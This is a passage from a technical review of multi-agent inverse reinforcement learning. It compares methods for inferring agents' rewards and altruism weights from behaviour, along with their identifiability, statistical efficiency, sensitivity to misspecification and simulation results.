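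Such exceptions are rare. For given policies, the equations that determine the rewards are polynomial in the altruism weights. When all the weights are zero, the rank condition guarantees a unique solution up to constants. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of zero volume, so Corollary 2 holds for almost every combination of known weights.

### Does the group theorem fix altruism?

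In Theorem 1, the observer doesn't know the altruism weights λ, and each of n + 1 agents appears in two groups. The observer can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if every agent's pair of groups meets the rank condition.

The proof supposes that the observer changes agent i's altruism weight by δ and tries to keep its predicted behaviour the same. The change adds δ/(n−1) × ∑ r̄_k(s) to the equation for agent i's policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider three ways to offset this term:

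- **Change agent i's value function.** The rank condition allows only constant changes, but the added term varies from state to state.
- **Change agent i's intrinsic reward.** The same change would have to work in both groups, even though agent i has different partners in each.
- **Change the partners' intrinsic rewards.** The observer would have to multiply them by λ_i/(λ_i + δ), which would change the partners' own predicted behaviour.

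The argument explains why different groups help, but the rank condition does not guarantee every step of it. In a game with only one state, the combined matrix has rank 1, which meets the condition, but λ has no effect on behaviour because the added term cannot vary between states. More generally, the theorem holds only if the partners are better off in some states than in others.

The step about agent i's own reward also requires assuming that the partners' average rewards, and not only their policies, differ between the groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the rewards must differ because the policies do, but two housemates can behave differently and still gain equally from warmth. If one often opens the window and the other never does, the agent faces different transition probabilities, yet a warm day is worth w + 2λ to the agent in both cases. If the housemates are selfish, their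 behaviour gives no information about w either, so the observer still can't separate w from λ.

The proof also considers only one kind of compensation at a time, but a rival explanation might change an agent's own reward, its partners' rewards and several altruism weights together. The main test has more than twice as many log-odds as unknowns, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that rival explanations rarely fit exactly. Rewards that nearly fit could still make λ hard to estimate from limited data.

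The argument also works for games with several QREs, because it uses only the equation that the observed policies satisfy in whichever QRE the agents reached.

In simulations, seeing several groups greatly reduced the errors for most methods, as a later section describes. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, but it does not establish how many groups or how much data an observer would need.

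### When rewards depend on everyone's actions

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow each agent's reward to depend on the whole group's actions. They seek the full set of feasible rewards, those consistent with the observed equilibrium, rather than a single reward.

One example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Let A be a hunter's payoff if both hunt the stag and D the payoff if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets C and the hare hunter gets B. If both always hunt the stag, an observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium can conclude only that A is at least as large as B. C and D could be anything. The rewards could therefore make the stag each hunter's best choice whatever the other does, which would remove the original game's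 dilemma.

Noisy behaviour reveals more. Suppose the hunters have β = 0.5 and β = 1 and choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. The observer knows both values of β and assumes that the hunters have the same payoffs. Each hunter responds to the other's frequency, which gives two equations:

0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = ln(0.89/0.11)

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which matches the payoffs that Freihaut and Ramponi used. The observer still can't find the four individual payoffs. If the hunters had shared the same β and hunted the stag equally often, the two equations would have been identical, and the observer couldn't have found the two differences either.

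In general, a QRE reveals only an agent's reward for each action averaged over what the others do, and only up to shaping. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this averaging by making each agent's intrinsic reward depend only on that agent's own action.

Freihaut and Ramponi make a similar assumption for two-player zero-sum games, where they take the reward to be a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. They conclude that behaviour then fixes the reward up to a constant. This is true in a one-shot game, but not always in a game with several states. If only one player's actions affect the next state, shaping the reward keeps it zero-sum and separable into these two parts, so the original ambiguity remains.

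### Zero-sum games with known features

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, obtain a unique answer in two-player zero-sum games by restricting each payoff to a weighted sum of d features known to the observer, such as the distance between two players on a board. The observer also knows β and has to find only the weights.

Taking logarithms turns the QRE conditions into linear equations in the feature weights. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations, one for each action's log-odds relative to a baseline action. Behaviour fixes the weights uniquely if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d, the number of weights. With ten actions each, the game has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights. When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues construct a set that contains all the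 feasible weights with high probability.

In an extended version of the paper, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same condition to Markov games and assume that weighted sums of the features also give the transition probabilities. These two requirements conflict. The probabilities of the possible next states must add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and pair of actions. Adding this constant to every action's value does not change behaviour, so the matrix can never have rank d. Behaviour can therefore fix the action values at each time step only up to a constant. The sets of feasible weights remain useful because they do not require a unique answer.

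### Inferring β and rewards together

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer knows β. Its method also covers two-player zero-sum games with known features. The observer first uses least squares to estimate β times the feature weights. To separate the two, the observer assumes that the weight vector has a known length, usually 1. If that length is 1, the length of the estimated vector is the estimate of β, and dividing the vector by this estimate gives the weights.

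Virk and colleagues prove that this gives a unique answer for one-shot games if and only if the matrix has rank d and the players do not choose completely at random. Play could be completely random because β is zero or because the payoffs give no reason to prefer any action.

Their simulations show how much a wrong value of β matters. The true value was 0.5. Assuming β = 1 gave an error of 0.50 in the feature weights, and assuming β = 0.25 gave an error of 1.04. Halving or doubling a vector of length 1 would produce almost exactly these errors. Estimating β together with the weights reduced the error to 0.12, about the same as the 0.14 from a method given the true β.

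The scale of the estimated weights and of β depends on the length the observer assumes. If the true length is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the estimated weights will be five times too small and β five times too large. The relative sizes of the weights will still be right, so the observer can tell which features matter most to the players.

For Markov games, Virk and colleagues assume that the features describe the action values directly, without restricting the transition probabilities in the same way. This avoids the conflict in Liao and colleagues' assumptions. But the rank condition then excludes any feature that depends only on the state, and reward shaping changes action values by a term of that kind. The answer is therefore unique partly because Virk and colleagues assume that shaped alternatives are impossible.

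| Result | Assumptions about rewards | What the observer must know | What behaviour can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Each intrinsic reward depends on its owner's action; each agent has one λ | β, γ and the transition probabilities | λ exactly and rewards up to a constant, with the exceptions above |
| Freihaut and Ramponi | None in the general case | β, γ and the transition probabilities | Rewards averaged over the others' actions, up to shaping |
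| Liao and colleagues | Zero-sum; weighted sum of features | β and the features | The feature weights in one-shot games, if the matrix has rank d |
| Virk and colleagues | Zero-sum; weighted sum of features | The features and the length of the weight vector | The feature weights and β, if the matrix has rank d and play is not random |

Only Villin and Dimitrakakis's result covers unknown altruism. The zero-sum results assume that the players' combined rewards are directly opposed, so an observer who applied them to two friends would interpret even their kindness as competitive.

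## Proofs about error: the statistical price of avoiding the equilibrium

Even when behaviour uniquely determines the rewards, an observer with limited data will estimate them with some error. Statisticians judge an estimator by how its error changes as data accumulate. An estimator is consistent if the probability that its estimate falls within any given distance of the truth approaches one as the sample grows. A consistent estimator is asymptotically efficient if no well-behaved estimator has smaller errors in large samples.

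For most of the estimators below, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. A more efficient estimator has a smaller constant multiplying 1/√N. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma have λ = 0.25, and the observer knows that β = 1 and that the players share one weight. If the observer sees both players equally often, the smallest achievable standard error is about 0.74/√N, or 0.074 after 100 choices and 0.0074 after 10,000.

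Full maximum likelihood chooses the rewards and the equilibrium that together make the data most probable. It is efficient when the model is right because it uses everything the model implies, including the information in each player's choices about the other's policy, which a plug-in estimate does not use.

### What a plug-in estimate loses

The loss of precision depends on how closely the model ties the agents together. In the prisoner's dilemma, a plug-in estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples if each player has its own weight, or if the observer sees both players equally often. But if the players share a weight and the observer sees 40 choices by player 1 for every choice by player 2, the plug-in estimate needs about three times as much data as maximum likelihood to be equally precise, however large the sample gets.

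The effect of an error also depends on whose policy the observer gets wrong. In the earlier joint project, the agent continues 80% of the time, which is the best soft policy for its rewards, and small changes around a maximum make little difference. If the observer uses a continuation rate that is 10 points too low, the estimated value of being in the project falls by 0.08, but if the rate is 2 points too low, it falls by only 0.004. Someone else's policy is not chosen to maximize the agent's value, so small errors in it can matter more. In the prisoner's dilemma, misjudging the partner's cooperation by 10 points changes the gain from cooperating by 0.125, and misjudging it by 2 points changes the gain by 0.025, exactly a fifth as much.

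This is why theorems for one agent do not carry over to games. As Dearing and Blevins recount, Aguirregabiria and Mira proved in 2002 that every pass of their nested pseudo-likelihood loop is efficient for a single agent if the initial frequencies are consistent. The proof relies on small errors in the agent's own policy having no first-order effect. In 2007, Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that the loop is not efficient in general when several agents interact.

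Rarely visited states cause the largest errors, which carry over to the reward estimates in common states. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices in a common state and only five times takes an action that leads to a state where a partner may share something worth 4 to the agent. The partner shares on two of the five visits, so the estimated sharing rate is 40%, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. With γ = 0.9, this puts an error of about 0.8 into the estimated reward for the action. Observing the action only five times adds a smaller error, about 0.45 when β = 1. A quantal response method could do better if it had learned the partner's rewards from other states and could use them to predict how often the partner would share.

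Small samples can also bias the estimate, because the calculation takes logarithms of the frequencies. An observer who sees ten decisions in the joint project has an 11% chance of never seeing the agent quit. If that happens, the estimated log-odds of continuing and the estimated altruism weight are both infinite. Blevins and Kim (2023), in *Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, cite bias from imprecise frequencies as one reason to go beyond the two-step estimate.

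### What the theorem for MA-AIRL covers

MA-AIRL, the adversarial method from the section on pseudo-likelihood, forms its pseudo-likelihood by multiplying together the probabilities of each agent's action given the actions of the others. Yu and colleagues prove a consistency theorem for it. As the number of recorded games grows, a point where the pseudo-likelihood's slope is zero approaches the maximiser of the full likelihood.

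The proof is short. The average slope is a weighted sum of the differences between the real conditional probabilities and those the candidate rewards predict. At the true rewards these differences are zero, so the average slope is zero too.

This step assumes that the agents are in a unique logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), the long-run result of agents taking turns to respond to one another's latest actions. It also assumes that the long-run conditional probabilities equal the softmax probabilities that the agents use on their turns. As explained earlier, this second assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma when the players differ in altruism.

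The resulting error can be small. Suppose β = 1, player 1 is selfish (λ = 0), player 2 has λ = 1, and the observer records each round after player 1 and then player 2 have moved. With unlimited data, the estimate of λ is exactly right for player 2 and 0.013 for player 1. Assuming the wrong equilibrium produced a larger error in the earlier example, where the players were in a QRE and the estimate settled at 0.22 instead of 0.25.

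Conditioning on actions doesn't necessarily reduce precision much, either. If both players have λ = 0.25 and are in an LSBRE, the variance of the pseudo-likelihood estimate is only 0.3% larger than that of maximum likelihood. But a posterior computed from this pseudo-likelihood would be too narrow. In the matching game, both players' conditional probabilities depend on whether they matched, so the pseudo-likelihood counts each round twice. The estimate is the same as under maximum likelihood, but the posterior's standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 1.4.

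The theorem guarantees that a good solution exists, but not that the algorithm will find it. MA-AIRL trains its classifiers on an approximation to the pseudo-likelihood, so the guarantee applies to the final rewards only if that training succeeds.

### When repeated passes go wrong

The nested pseudo-likelihood loop can stop only at a fixed point, where the policies are in equilibrium under the fitted rewards, and there may be several fixed points. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) defines the nested pseudo-likelihood estimate as the one with the highest pseudo-likelihood. In games, this estimate is consistent but has a larger variance than the maximum likelihood estimate. However, the loop may end at a different fixed point.

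In 2010 Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler used a model of two firms to show that this can happen even with very good starting values. Kasahara and Shimotsu found in 2012 that the loop is inconsistent when its updates are unstable at the true equilibrium. As Dearing and Blevins explain, this essentially means that players who kept responding to one another would drift away from that equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each pass multiplies a small gap between the players' cooperation rates by about

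β(1 + λ) × p(1 − p)

where p is the equilibrium rate of cooperation. With β = 1 and λ = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.30 and the gap closes. In the earlier example with β = 5 and λ = 3/7, where both players really cooperate half the time, the multiplier is 1.79, so the gap keeps growing. The loop finally settles where one player supposedly cooperates 88% of the time and the other 2%, with a shared altruism weight of about 0.36 instead of 0.43.

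An observer could notice the error because this answer fits badly, giving each observed choice a typical probability of 22%, compared with 50% at the true equilibrium. But the loop does not correct the error, because it moves away from the right answer even when it starts nearby. Stopping early helps only partly. The estimate after any fixed number of passes is still consistent, but three passes enlarge the initial gap nearly sixfold, and Dearing and Blevins report severe bias in large but finite samples.

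The loop can fail even at a stable equilibrium. Blevins and Kim cite a result by Aguirregabiria and Marcoux (2021) that this can happen when the updates would be stable with unlimited data but are unstable in the sample. For instance, a true multiplier of 0.95 might be estimated as 1.05. Aguirregabiria and Marcoux proposed a different way of updating the policies that makes unstable fixed points easier to reach. Blevins and Kim adapted the loop to games in which players move one at a time at random moments, and derived a corresponding condition for convergence. In their simulations, this condition held more often than the one for simultaneous moves.

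### Efficient pseudo-likelihood

Dearing and Blevins changed the update so that it takes the players' effects on one another into account. Their method keeps a current estimate of the value of each action to each player. For any candidate rewards, it computes

new values = old values − J⁻¹ × (old values − values implied by the candidate rewards and the old values)

The bracket measures how far the old values are from equilibrium under the candidate. The matrix J measures how this mismatch changes when the values change. The formula is close to Newton's method for solving equations, except that J stays fixed while the observer searches for the best rewards and is updated only between passes.

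The unstable prisoner's dilemma shows why this works. Suppose the two players' values are out of balance by a small amount d. Their soft responses are then out of balance by 1.79d, and the nested loop adopts those responses, so the imbalance grows. The new method computes the mismatch, d − 1.79d = −0.79d, divides it by −0.79 to recover d, and subtracts d from the old imbalance, leaving zero. From observed cooperation rates of 52% and 48%, one pass of the new method moves both to almost exactly 50%, and the shared weight stays at 0.43.

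With this update, a small error in the starting values therefore has no first-order effect on the result in games, the same property that made the original loop efficient for one agent. Dearing and Blevins use this to prove that every pass, including the first, gives a consistent estimate with the same large-sample distribution as maximum likelihood. Further passes still help in finite samples. If the starting frequencies have errors of order N^(−1/2), the gap between the kth estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate is of order N^(−(k+1)/2). With 10,000 observations, sampling error is of order 1/100. The first pass comes within order 1/10,000 of the maximum likelihood estimate, and the second within order 1/1,000,000.

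The proof assumes consistent starting estimates, data from a single equilibrium, and an invertible J. Invertibility rules out borderline cases such as the matching game at β = 2, where one equilibrium is about to split into three. Invertibility does not require stability, so the theorem covers equilibria at which the nested loop fails.

The Newton-like update is what makes the estimates efficient. A change of variables, from choice probabilities to the values of actions, keeps the computation manageable. If the update worked on probabilities directly, as the nested loop does, it could produce a probability below 0 or above 1. The observer would also have to solve a large system of equations again for every candidate reward, and the search might have several peaks. Values can be any real number, and the softmax rule turns them into proper probabilities afterwards. When the reward is a weighted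 sum of known features, the new values are

A × (feature weights) + b

where the observer computes A and b once per pass. Finding the weights is then an ordinary softmax regression with a single peak.

If the intrinsic rewards are known, the altruism weight λ is one of these weights. If they are unknown, the search is no longer easy, which is also true of the simple plug-in regression, but the efficiency proof still holds.

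The drawback of the efficient method is that it solves a larger system of equations. The nested loop handles one player at a time, so each of its systems has one equation per state. The efficient method handles all players and actions together. With three agents, 512 states and five actions, as in one of Villin and Dimitrakakis's groups, each system grows from 512 equations to 7,680. By Dearing and Blevins's worst-case formulas, a pass then takes 1,125 times as much arithmetic, although most games need much less because many of their transitions are impossible.

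### Conditioning on the equilibrium that was played

When a game has several equilibria, maximum likelihood keeps its guarantees only if the observer searches all of them. Plug-in methods need no such search, because the observed frequencies come from the equilibrium the agents played. Efficient pseudo-likelihood also avoids the search, because it starts from the observed behaviour and so converges to the maximum likelihood solution nearby.

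This requires all the data that go into one set of frequencies to come from one equilibrium. Dearing and Blevins state this as an assumption and note that it is common in the literature. Suppose the observer watches many pairs play the matching game with β = 3, and three-quarters of the pairs mostly meet at A while the rest mostly meet at B. In either equilibrium the players pick their usual option 93% of the time, so the pooled frequency of A is about 71%, although no pair chooses A at that rate. An observer who plugs in the pooled frequency concludes that matching is worth 0.71 to the players, when it is worth 1, and more pairs in the same proportions will not correct the error.

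Estimating each group's policies separately, as Villin and Dimitrakakis's PORP does, avoids the problem if the observer sees each group for long enough. It does not help if the observer sees only a few choices from each of many groups, or if one group switches equilibrium halfway through the record.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the model is right. If it is wrong, the extra information that makes maximum likelihood efficient can cause error. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma has λ = 0.25 and responds to a partner who cooperates 80% of the time out of habit. With β = 1, player 1 cooperates 27% of the time. Plugging in the partner's real rate recovers λ = 0.25 from player 1's choices. Fitting a QRE with a shared weight to the same choices implies that the partner also cooperates 27% of the time, and gives an estimate of λ = 0.07.

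Both families also rely on softmax choice. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in such a model an observer can tolerate, given unlimited data on a single agent. The observer fits one model while the agent follows another, and the error is harmless if the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. The stricter of their two standards of equivalence requires the two rewards to rank every pair of policies the same way, and the looser one requires only that the same policies be best.

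For the softmax model that Ramachandran and Amir used, in which an action's value assumes perfect choices later on, the results are as follows.

| What the observer gets wrong | Ranking of all policies | Best policies |
|---|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β | Correct | Correct |
| The form of the noise, if every action is possible and the best ones are likeliest | Can be wrong | Correct |
| The discount factor γ | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
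| The transition probabilities | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

If the agent's values include a bonus for future randomness, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, a wrong β is still harmless by the strict standard, but no other error is. The second row no longer holds in general, because such an agent may prefer an inferior action that keeps more options open. Under a model that assumes perfect choices, no error is harmless.

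A wrong β can distort the estimate of altruism, λ, despite what the first row of the table suggests. The error is harmless when it only multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant. If an experimenter has fixed the agent's own payoffs in money, the reward cannot be rescaled, so the error goes into λ instead, as in the first section's choice between A and B. If the intrinsic rewards are unknown, a wrong β does not affect λ as long as all agents actually share one β and the prior does not limit the size of the rewards.

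Meeting the looser standard in the second row also gives little information about altruism. In the choice between A and B, knowing that the agent prefers A shows only that λ is below 0.5.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measured the distance between rewards and found that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can lead to a reward far from the correct one if the model's predictions are unaffected by reward shaping. The result surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct reward.

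Shaping explains why. Suppose two rewards differ only by shaping with a potential of 100 on one state. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves identically under both, so an observer who assumes that γ cannot tell them apart. But if the true γ is 0.91, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and one of the rewards in effect contains an extra penalty of 1 for every entry into that state. Potentials can be any size, so the error can be too. A prior that makes very large potentials improbable limits the error in practice, and Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the observer can restrict the possible rewards.

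*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also considers policies that differ slightly from the model's predictions, with no particular pattern. None of the standard models is robust to such deviations. For example, an agent with a faint preference for A over B might pick A 50.1% of the time. A slight deviation could lower that to 49.9%, and an observer would then infer a preference for B. Robustness in these theorems requires a guarantee for every possible reward, so they do not show that a typical error will be large.

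### Efficient inference with flexible estimators

The efficiency results for pseudo-likelihood assume that the reward has a fixed, finite number of unknown parameters. Modern methods often use neural networks or other flexible models, whose errors shrink more slowly than 1/√N, and a plug-in estimate computed from their output inherits those errors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to remove most of the error for a single agent. The observer chooses a summary, such as the value of a policy, computes a plug-in estimate of it, and adds a correction computed from the data.

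They start from the fact that the logarithm of the agent's policy is itself a reward that explains its behaviour. In the joint project, the agent continues 80% of the time, so this reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for continuing and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for quitting. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Always continuing is therefore worth 0.62 less than always quitting under either reward. The observer can compare policies without knowing the true reward, as long as γ and the transition probabilities stay the same.

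As a simplified example of the correction, suppose the true probability of continuing is 80%, the summary is just its logarithm, ln 0.8, and a flexible model estimates the probability at 75%. The plug-in estimate is ln 0.75 = −0.288, which is too low by 0.065. The correction is the observed frequency of continuing divided by the model's probability, minus one. With plenty of data, the observed frequency is close to 0.8, so the correction is about 0.8/0.75 − 1 = 0.067. Adding it gives −0.221, an error of only 0.002. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error.

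The model of the policy can therefore be quite rough. Its error only has to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of trajectories, if the other estimated quantities meet similar conditions. With 10,000 trajectories, N^(−1/4) is 0.1 and N^(−1/2) is 0.01, so the product of two errors of about 0.1 is no larger than ordinary sampling error. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is then efficient and has valid confidence intervals. They assume that the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability, and they require either fresh data for the correction or a scheme that rotates which part of the data is used for fitting and which for correction.

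The method still assumes softmax choice and a known γ, so the misspecification results apply to it too. If an agent's partners in a game have fixed policies, an observer could treat them as part of the environment and use the method to draw valid inferences about the agent's combined reward. Dividing that reward into the agent's own gain and its concern for others would still require the different groups or known payoffs discussed earlier, and the theorem does not cover the errors this step would add.

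## Simulations that run both methods on the same data

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the agents' rewards and altruism weights and can therefore compare each estimate with the true value. Villin and Dimitrakakis ran their two methods, DRP and PORP, on the same simulated games. DRP solves for an equilibrium under every candidate reward, while PORP infers the policies first. PORP was more accurate when the observer saw several groups, but DRP was more accurate in the main test when the observer saw only one.

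### The main test

The main test used random Markov games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Each game had four agents, who can form four groups of three. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each agent a random altruism weight λ and an intrinsic reward of 1 for a random subset of state-action pairs and 0 for the rest. The agents then played a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The observer saw 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, split evenly between the groups, or about 98 observations per state for each group. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

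The errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. If random guesses are drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, as the true weights are, their expected squared error is 16.7. A score of 0.024 would then correspond to a typical error of about 0.6 in λ, and always guessing λ = 0 would score 0.5.

| Method | Groups seen | Altruism error | Typical miss in λ | Reward error | Seconds |
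|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 4 | 0.024 ± 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.065 | 384 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.8 | 0.091 | 6,200 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 4 | 0.392 ± 0.156 | 2.6 | 0.338 | 684 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 ± 0.008 | 1.0 | 0.120 | 900 |
| PORP, stability gap | 1 | 0.352 ± 0.133 | 2.4 | 0.474 | 296 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 1 | 1.431 ± 0.118 | 4.9 | 1.003 | 277 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 ± 0.156 | 3.8 | 1.526 | 312 |
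| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 ± 0.435 | 7.4 | 1.555 | 2,917 |

The reward errors are useful mainly for ranking the methods, because their scale is doubtful. Villin and Dimitrakakis label the column "×10³". Taken literally, this would make even the worst method's error less than 0.2% of the error from random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the last two methods infer the agents' rewards incorrectly.

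With four groups, PORP with the stability gap had the smallest errors, and DRP's were a little larger. If we treat the two methods' averages as independent, the difference in altruism error is about twice its standard error, and the difference in reward error is about four times its standard error.

PORP's altruism error was 16 times as large with the imitation gap as with the stability gap. Both versions infer the policies first, and both gaps are zero under exactly the same rewards. Inferring the policies first therefore can't fully explain PORP's good result with the stability gap. The choice of gap, or the settings that go with it, must also matter a great deal.

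### One group reverses the order

When all 200 trajectories came from a single group, DRP's altruism error was 0.059 and PORP's, with the stability gap, was 0.352. DRP's estimates of λ were typically off by 1.0 and PORP's by 2.4, which is a little better than always estimating 0. Using one group instead of several raised DRP's error by about half and PORP's almost fifteenfold. PORP's results also varied widely between games. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.42, which is larger than its average error, so PORP probably did well in some games and very badly in a few.

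DRP's accuracy here is surprising, because one group's behaviour can fit almost any altruism weights (see the section on identification). Something other than behaviour must be narrowing the range of weights, most likely the prior. In the earlier stove example, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the agent's own enjoyment of warmth left λ uncertain by 0.2. Narrowing that prior to 0.06 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.03. DRP's prior on intrinsic rewards was six to seven times narrower than PORP's.

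A narrow prior of this kind attributes most of what an agent does for a shared outcome to altruism. This is usually right in the random games, because each agent's rewards are independent of the others'. It would be a poor assumption for agents who each want the same outcome for themselves, such as two housemates who both like a warm house.

PORP also gives less weight to data from a single group, because the constant c sets how much each state counts, regardless of the amount of data. With c = 15, the value in an earlier version of the paper, an agent in one group counts as 15 observations per state, although the observer has about 390. When the observer sees all four groups, each agent appears in three of them and counts as 45 observations per state, although the observer has only about 293. Going from one group to four therefore triples the weight PORP gives to an agent's behaviour, while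 the actual number of observations per state falls by a quarter. Some of PORP's improvement may come from this extra weight rather than from the variety of partners. Repeating the single-group test with a larger c would separate the two effects.

### The two baselines

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested MA-AIRL, the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues, and a newer method called multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL). MAMQL learns how valuable each combination of actions is to an agent and averages over what the other agents are likely to do. Both methods are common baselines, and *MA-UITD* (2026) uses the same pair.

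Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both baselines to estimate altruism weights and gave them the true value of β, which DRP and PORP did not have. But the baselines used data from only one group, so the fair comparison is with the other single-group results. MAMQL's altruism error of 0.855 was more than twice PORP's and 14 times DRP's. MA-AIRL's error of 3.313 is close to the worst possible average of 3.5, which an observer would get by always picking whichever of −5 and 5 was further from the truth.

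These results provide little evidence about pseudo-likelihood in general, even though *DIML* (2026) describes MA-AIRL as relying on "(pseudo-)likelihood objectives". MA-AIRL assumes that agents respond to one another's actual moves, but the agents in these simulations chose independently. Neither baseline was originally designed to separate altruism from intrinsic reward.

### Running time

DRP took three times as long as PORP with the stability gap when there was one group, and 16 times as long when there were four. DRP has to compute another equilibrium at every step for each extra group, whereas the extra groups increased PORP's running time by less than a third.

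The methods did not all run on the same hardware. Villin and Dimitrakakis used a machine with a fast processor and a graphics card, and ran DRP and the imitation gap on the processor because both were faster there. The times therefore compare each method on hardware that suits it, which is what a user would care about, but the ratio of 16 does not measure how much more arithmetic one method does than the other. A solver that made better use of a graphics card could reduce the ratio.

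An earlier version of the paper timed the methods on a single processor, in much smaller games with two players, five states and three actions. It sampled with both a Langevin walk and Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes random jumps and accepts or rejects each one.

| Method | Langevin walk, seconds | Metropolis–Hastings, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 1,098 | 933 |
| DRP | 1,785 | 733 |
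| PORP, imitation gap | 6,897 | 4,711 |

DRP was the fastest method with Metropolis–Hastings. PORP's speed advantage depends on the size of the game, because when a game is small enough to compute an equilibrium quickly, PORP's extra step of sampling policies can take more time than it saves.

### More players and more data

A second set of random games had four players, 16 states and five actions, with six agents who could form 15 groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the number of trajectories and the number of groups. Separating altruism from intrinsic rewards was extremely difficult with one group and much easier with five. The drawback of adding groups was that, when the total number of trajectories was fixed, each group supplied fewer of them.

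DRP did well with a single group but not in these games, where its errors even grew with more trajectories. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that fitting QREs becomes harder with larger datasets. But the equilibrium for a given candidate reward doesn't depend on the data, so computing it is no harder with more trajectories. The cause is more likely to be how DRP searches through the candidates.

An exact Bayesian calculation with the right model and prior cannot get worse on average as data accumulate. DRP's algorithm can, because it keeps drawing β from the prior. Ten times as much data makes the slope of the log-likelihood ten times as steep, and its changes between draws of β ten times as large. The slope of the log-prior and the noise that the algorithm deliberately adds stay the same. The prior can therefore keep the estimates reasonable when there is little data, but with a lot of data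 its influence is too weak to do so, and the algorithm follows a likelihood averaged over mostly wrong values of β.

PORP's algorithm also draws β from the prior, but c fixes how strongly the rewards are pulled. More data make the sampled policies more accurate without making the walk more erratic. This would explain why PORP did not have the same problem, though Villin and Dimitrakakis did not test this explanation.

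The step size could also cause problems. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on quantal response methods, the log-likelihood curves more sharply as the observer sees more choices. A plain Langevin walk with ε = 0.01 would overstate the variance of λ by about 30% after 50 choices. After 250 choices, it would overshoot by more with each step and never settle.

Villin and Dimitrakakis protect against this by using a variant that rescales each step according to the size of recent slopes. They depend on it heavily, because with the step size and prior width they list for DRP, the prior alone would make a plain walk overshoot, ending each step about 79 times as far from the prior's centre as it began. They observe that their posteriors should be well-behaved under a Gaussian prior, but they do not prove that the walk converges for either method.

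### Changing the noise and the priors

Villin and Dimitrakakis ran three further tests with three players, 343 states, five actions and five random seeds.

In the first, they varied the agents' true β. Inference was difficult when the agents were close to random or close to perfect, and PORP with the stability gap was steady between 0.05 and 0.5. A simple calculation shows why the extremes are hard. Suppose an observer who knows β sees 100 choices between two options whose values differ by 1. At β = 0.1, the standard error of the estimated difference is 2.0, twice the true difference. At β = 2.4, it is 0.15. At β = 10, the agent will probably never pick the worse option in 100 choices, so the observer learns which option is better but not by how much.

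These numbers make it unclear what β means in the experiments. In the earlier version of the paper, β is a temperature, with choice probabilities proportional to exp(value/β), so a small β means precise choices. The later version uses exp(β × value), as in the rest of this comparison, so a small β means nearly random choices. Both versions give the true β in the main test as 0.1. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent takes the better one 99.995% of the time under the first definition and 52% of the time under the second.

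The experiments make more sense under the first definition, in which β is a temperature. Villin and Dimitrakakis justify their exponential prior on β by saying that demonstrations are "mostly low-entropy", meaning that agents usually choose decisively. An exponential prior favours values near zero, which produce decisive choices only if β is a temperature. The accuracy of the reward estimates also supports the first definition. Under the second, a reward of 1 would change the log-odds of an action by only about 0.1, while the sampling error in those log-odds would be about 0.18 even after combining three groups, so an observer could hardly tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0.

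If the code treats β as a temperature, the agents in the main test had a rationality parameter of 10 in the usual sense, which makes multiple equilibria more likely. In the earlier example where two players must match on their first move to collect a lasting reward, three equilibria then exist when both players have λ above about −0.98, rather than only above 1.2.

The second test varied the observer's belief about β, from a uniform prior to one concentrated near the lowest permitted value. Neither method's reward estimates changed much, which fits the earlier point that a wrong β mostly rescales unknown rewards. The test does not show that estimates are robust in experiments where people play for known amounts of money, because there a wrong β distorts λ.

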